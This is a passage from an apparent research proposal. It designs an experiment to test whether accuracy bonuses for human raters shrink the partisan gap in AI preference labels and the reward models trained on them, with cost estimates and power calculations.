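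Payment for a tie is harder to set than payment for "don't know" in a survey, where a correct answer paid more. Without an answer key, raters can't earn that higher payment by choosing A or B, so they could collect the bonus by calling every pair a tie. Draws and colleagues warn about this kind of incentive, using the example of workers who judge whether products match a search for "paella pan" and earn a bonus for every match they report. A company would probably have to pay the same for a tie as for a choice and include test items with an obvious winner to catch raters who overuse ties.

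If a tie is worth 0.85 to each of three raters from the model, two of them choose it. Dave, the unsure cheerleader, chooses the tie because the congenial response is worth only 0.75 to him. Fay, who has no partisan bias but likes response B's tone, also chooses the tie because B is worth 0.8 to her. Gina is 90 percent sure that A is more accurate and has no other preference, so A is worth 0.9 to her and she chooses it. The company avoids Dave's partisan guess but also loses Fay's honest opinion.

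If half of all labels became ties, the company would need two comparisons for every usable choice. At 50 cents per comparison, 100,000 usable choices would cost $100,000 instead of $50,000.

A developer can still use ties by counting each one as half a label for A and half for B, but this makes the partisan gap misleading. Suppose 80 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans would choose A, and a random half of each party's labels turn into ties. The shares become 65 and 45 percent, so the gap falls from 40 points to 20, although the raters who still choose are as partisan as before. A's lead in the reward model also falls, from 0.41 to 0.20. A company should therefore also measure the gap among the labels that aren't ties.

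### Who writes the key

Test items and expert checks depend on somebody's judgement, and if that person is biased, the bonus rewards raters for sharing the bias. Suppose a company writes 40 political test items, 30 of which can be settled by official statistics. The other ten are matters of opinion, and the company's answer key takes the Democratic side on eight and the Republican side on two. If a Democrat and a Republican both get the 30 factual items right and follow their party on the rest, the Democrat scores 38 and the Republican 32.

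At 50 cents per item, the Democrat earns $19 and the Republican $16. If the company instead pays a single $20 bonus for scoring at least 35, the Democrat gets $20 and the Republican gets nothing, though they know the facts equally well. Paying per item at least limits the damage from a biased key. If the company also stops hiring raters who miss the threshold, the pool becomes more Democratic. The company may then use a reward model trained on that pool's labels to select the next test items, which would pass the bias on.

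An answer key can reward partisanship even when all its answers are correct. If the correct answer favors Democrats on 32 of 40 factual items, a Democrat who always picks the response that favors their own party scores 32 without knowing anything, and a Republican who does the same scores 8. If 20 items favored each party, both would score 20, which is no better than guessing.

Before any rater sees the items, the company could ask people from both parties to write the answer key and keep only the items on which they agree. Most of the remaining items would probably concern facts with an official source, as in the survey experiments. For the other comparisons, the company could pay a flat fee and balance the pool of raters.

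## An experiment that would test the question directly

No published experiment appears to have recruited raters whose party is known, asked them to compare AI responses, and paid a random group of them for accuracy, though a few studies have some of these features. A direct test would not be very expensive, since about 850 raters would be enough to compare flat pay with pay for correct answers.

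### The closest experiments so far

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a bonus for accurate fact-checking. They asked workers on Prolific whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and let them search the internet. Some workers could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by rating at least six sentences and getting at least 80 percent right. On sentences that an AI fact-checker had been unsure about, accuracy was 67.3 percent without the bonus and 68.9 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 8.

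The result is discouraging but not conclusive. The average rater fell well short of 80 percent, so many may have assumed they would not earn the bonus. The tutorial had also told all raters why errors in AI text matter and asked them to put quality before quantity, so the experiment measured the effect of adding money to that appeal. The bonus raised accuracy from 61.4 to 67.1 percent on the sentences that the AI fact-checker had got wrong, which were also harder for people, but the increase was barely statistically significant. Jain and colleagues reported no results by party.

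Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymised responses from 24 language models on 30 political issues. Its raters and format would suit this experiment, and its size suggests that recruiting enough partisans should not be an obstacle. But the raters judged which way the responses leaned instead of which was better, and the treatment was an instruction telling the models to be neutral.

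In *Monetary Incentive Effects on Partisan Disbelief*, a trial registered for February 2026, participants estimate how accurately each party's supporters answer partisan factual questions. Some can earn up to $1 for a close estimate. However, the participants judge other people's answers rather than a chatbot's.

### Raters and pay

The researchers should recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and ask about party at least a week before the labelling so that the question doesn't remind raters of their loyalties. Some people will drop out during the delay. *Bias in the Loop* left a week between a survey and an annotation task, and only 39 percent of the people it invited came back. The design below needs 1,704 raters, so at that rate the researchers would have to survey about 4,400 people.

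They would assign raters at random to four groups:

| Group | Pay on top of the base rate | Added message |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | $2.60, whatever the rater chooses | None |
| Request | $2.60, whatever the rater chooses | An appeal to be as accurate as possible |
| Bonus | 20 cents for each correct factual comparison | An explanation of the bonus |
| Bonus and tie | The same, plus 12 cents for each "no clear difference" on a factual comparison | An explanation of both payments |

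Raters with flat pay earn about $2.60, which is what a rater in the bonus group earns for getting 13 of 20 factual comparisons right. All groups follow the same written guideline, under which a response with a factual error should lose to one without. If only the bonus group received this guideline, the groups would differ in what they were asked to judge as well as in their incentives.

Every rater can answer "no clear difference", but only the bonus-and-tie group earns money for it. If only that group had the option, we couldn't tell whether the option or the payment had changed its answers. A blind guess earns 10 cents on average, so a tie has to pay more than that. At 12 cents, a rater who cares only about money will choose a tie when she is less than 60 percent sure of the correct answer.

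Annotators are told that the bonus covers comparisons that official sources can settle, but not which ones these are. Liu and colleagues similarly recommend hiding which items are tests.

### Comparisons

Each rater would judge 20 factual pairs and 10 each of mixed, value and non-political pairs. Only the factual pairs have an answer key.

Each factual pair has two responses of about equal length, one of which contains a wrong figure. The accurate response suits Democrats in half the pairs and Republicans in the other half, so a rater who always picks the response that suits her party gets half of them right. Before the study begins, a panel of three Democrats and three Republicans checks each pair against a named official source and records which party each response suits. The researchers keep only the pairs on which all six agree, and store the answer key in a sealed registration that nobody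 can alter. Keeping only these pairs probably makes payment look more effective, because it leaves out the facts that partisans dispute most.

Some of the factual pairs should concern little-known claims, because chatbot users ask about many things that raters have never heard of. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) note in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* that earlier experiments mostly used published statistics and headlines that fact-checkers had already debunked. They expected partisans who meet an unfamiliar claim to form a sincere belief in it, which payment would not remove.

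A mixed pair also contains one wrong figure, but its two responses reach opposite conclusions, for example on whether a carbon tax was worth its cost. These pairs test whether a rater who is paid to check figures will reject a wrong one when it supports a conclusion she likes.

Stray and colleagues have published suitable material for the value pairs. They took 200 prompts on 20 contested issues from Reddit posts and had one model write a response from each side. For each issue, two prompts are neutral and eight lean toward one side or the other, some of them strongly. The experiment should use the same number of prompts from each side, because raters may favor whichever response agrees with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats this tendency as a separate bias from a general preference for one political side.

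That paper also conjectures that the bias toward agreement is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses, as Meta's raters did for Llama 2. An experiment with ready-made prompts might therefore find a smaller partisan gap than there is in a company's own data.

The non-political pairs should show almost no partisan gap. If they do show one, the two groups of raters probably differ in something besides politics, such as age or education.

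### Searching, guessing and carelessness

Four of the non-political pairs concern facts that hardly anyone knows but that one search can settle, such as the length of a minor river. Raters who don't search should get half of them right. Suppose the flat-pay group gets 55 percent right and the bonus group gets 70 percent. If everyone who searches finds the answer, then 10 percent of the flat-pay group searched, compared with 40 percent of the bonus group. If raters searched just as often on political facts, 90 percent of the flat-pay group and 60 percent of the bonus group relied on memory and instinct. That difference alone could reduce the partisan gap by a third.

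The researchers can check whether raters are guessing what the payer wants by asking everyone at the end which response in each value pair they think the study's organisers prefer. If the bonus moves raters toward those responses, they were probably trying to please the payer. The researchers could also tell only half of the bonus group that both parties helped write the answer key. If the bonus moves Republicans less when they know this, some of the Republicans who weren't told were probably guessing what a liberal payer wanted to hear.

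Raters should see four comparisons again later in the session, with the two responses in reverse order. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeated items and random ordering to find labels that don't reflect a real preference. The repeats also show whether payment has made raters more careful, which can hide part of its effect on the partisan gap. For example, if payment cut the share of random labels from a quarter to a tenth, a real fall of a third in the gap would look like a fall of only a fifth.

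At 50 cents per comparison, 54 comparisons for each of 1,704 raters, plus the additional pay, would cost about $50,000 before platform fees and the first survey. That is a tenth of the smaller data contract that Lambert describes. At three minutes each, the comparisons would take nearly three hours, so raters would need two sittings. The researchers would have to check that no group loses more raters than the others between sittings.

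### The regression and the number of raters

For each type of pair, the main analysis is a regression of the label on party, treatment and their interaction:

label = b₀ + b₁ × Democrat + b₂ × bonus + b₃ × (Democrat × bonus)

The label is 1 if the rater chose the response that suits Democrats, 0 if she chose the other, and 0.5 for a tie. "Democrat" and "bonus" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose that 60 percent of Democrats and 41 percent of Republicans choose the response that suits Democrats under flat pay, and that the bonus changes these shares to 57 percent of Democrats and 44 percent of Republicans. Then b₀ is 0.41, b₁ is the partisan gap under flat pay, 0.19, b₂ is 0.03, and b₃ is the change in the gap, −0.06.

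It is reasonable to base the number of raters on a fall of 0.06, the average effect of payment in the survey experiments.

- A label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.25.
- Labels from the same rater resemble one another. With a within-rater correlation of 0.05, 20 labels carry less information than 20 independent ones, and the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The variance of a rater's average label is therefore 0.25 × 1.95 / 20, or about 0.0244.
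- The change in the gap depends on four averages, one for each party in each of two groups. With n raters behind each average, its variance is 4 × 0.0244 / n, or about 0.0975 / n.
- For an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level, the change must be 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 + 0.84). The standard error can therefore be at most 0.06 / 2.8, or about 0.0214.
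- Setting 0.0975 / n equal to 0.0214² gives an n of about 213.

Two groups therefore need about 850 raters, and all four need 1,704. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| True fall in the gap | Raters per party and group, correlation 0.05 | Raters per party and group, correlation 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 851 | 2,094 |
| 0.06 | 213 | 524 |
| 0.10 | 77 | 189 |
| 0.13 | 46 | 112 |

The last row roughly corresponds to reducing a gap of 0.19 by 70 percent, as in the inflation experiment by Rholes and Wabitsch. The first row may be more realistic for preference labels, because raters can justify a partisan choice by tone. Nobody has published the within-rater correlation for partisan preference labels. It could well exceed 0.05 if some raters follow their party on nearly every pair and others hardly ever do. A pilot with 100 raters would give a rough estimate, which the researchers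 could use to adjust the numbers.

The calculation covers only the factual pairs. With ten value pairs per rater, half the number of factual pairs, the smallest fall the experiment could reliably detect rises only from 0.060 to 0.073. Halving the number of raters instead would raise it to 0.085.

The experiment also needs many different pairs if its results are to generalise to other prompts. Suppose the effect of payment varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.10. If every rater judged the same 20 factual pairs, the standard error would rise from 0.021 to 0.031 once it accounted for this variation. Drawing each rater's 20 pairs at random from a pool of 200 would keep it at about 0.023.

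Before they start, the researchers should name the comparison between flat pay and the bonus on factual pairs as the main test. If they gave all three treatments equal standing and corrected for the extra tests, they would need about 284 raters from each party in each group.

### From labels to reward models

In the second stage, the researchers train reward models on each group's labels and use them to score new pairs of responses that no rater saw. In one set, the two responses in each pair are equally accurate but lean toward different parties. For example, both could give the correct unemployment figures, but one credits a Democratic president and the other the Federal Reserve. The researchers use a second set, in which the responses are equal in slant but not in accuracy, to test whether the bonus made the reward model better at recognising errors.

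Training only one model per group on all its labels would miss most of payment's effect, because opposite shifts cancel out in a balanced pool. The table uses the percentages from the regression example and assumes that the reward model learns the raters' average preference exactly.

| Raters whose labels train the model | Lead of the response that suits Democrats, flat pay | Lead with the bonus |
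|---|---|---|
| Democrats only | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 70% Democrats | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Half from each party | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Republicans only | −0.36 | −0.24 |

The researchers should therefore also train separate models on Democrats' and Republicans' labels. In the example, the distance between the two models falls from 0.77 to 0.52. Ali and colleagues have already trained models this way on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, using identical settings.

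The language model a reward model is built on can also hide the effect of payment. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The models based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, and those based on Gemma to words about love and friendship. In one run, the difference narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped shrinking. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to remove most of the difference, and reward models based on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the others after that many.

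Each group in the proposed experiment would produce only 21,300 labels, not counting the repeats. The researchers should start all the reward models from the same language model, then repeat the process with another one. They should also retrain each model perhaps 20 times on different random draws of raters, because any accident in a single model's training affects all its scores, even if it scores thousands of new pairs.

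### What the possible results would mean

If the gap falls on factual pairs, stays the same on value pairs, and accuracy rises, payment works on raters much as it does on survey respondents. A company could then use it for political prompts with checkable answers, and would need balanced rater pools or clearer guidelines for the rest. If the gap on mixed pairs doesn't change, raters are probably still choosing based on the verdict, and the bonus would help little on the many prompts that combine facts and values.

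A smaller partisan gap on factual pairs would be less valuable if accuracy did not also rise. The company would be paying for more agreement between raters from different parties, who would favor their own party less often without choosing the right response more often, as happened when Prior and colleagues appealed for accuracy in 2008.

A smaller partisan gap on value pairs would need careful interpretation, because those pairs have no correct answer. If Republicans and Democrats moved toward each other, the bonus may have made raters more even-handed. If Republicans moved toward the liberal responses while Democrats stayed where they were, and Republicans also said the organisers preferred those responses, they were more likely guessing what the organisers wanted.

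Payment might also not narrow the gap at all. With 213 raters per party and group, an estimate of exactly zero would have a margin of error of about 0.042, small enough to rule out the average survey effect but not a fall of 0.03. If payment narrowed the gap on well-known statistics but not on unfamiliar claims, that would support Stein and colleagues' prediction that the remaining bias is sincere. If it didn't narrow the gap on either, the repeated comparisons and the time raters spent would help show whether they had ignored the bonus or had already been doing their best.

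If the request reduced the gap as much as the bonus did, it would be the cheaper way to reduce it. But the comparison between those two groups has the same margin of error, so a small advantage for the bonus could go undetected. In the bonus-and-tie group, the gap also has to shrink among the labels that aren't ties, because otherwise the payment has only removed labels.

Payment might narrow the partisan gap in the labels without changing the reward model trained on both parties' labels. If the separate Democratic and Republican models still move closer together, opposite shifts have cancelled out in the combined model, and payment would still help a company with mostly Democratic raters. If the separate models don't change either, the most likely reasons are that there are too few labels or that the original language model strongly influences the reward models. The researchers could test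 whether there are too few labels by training on a quarter, half and all of them to see whether an effect begins to appear.

The bonus could also improve the reward model without changing the partisan gap. If Democrats and Republicans both became more likely to choose the accurate response, by the same amount, the gap on each pair would stay the same, but the reward model would get better at distinguishing correct figures from incorrect ones. A company that measured only the gap could miss the improvement to its chatbot and cancel the bonus.
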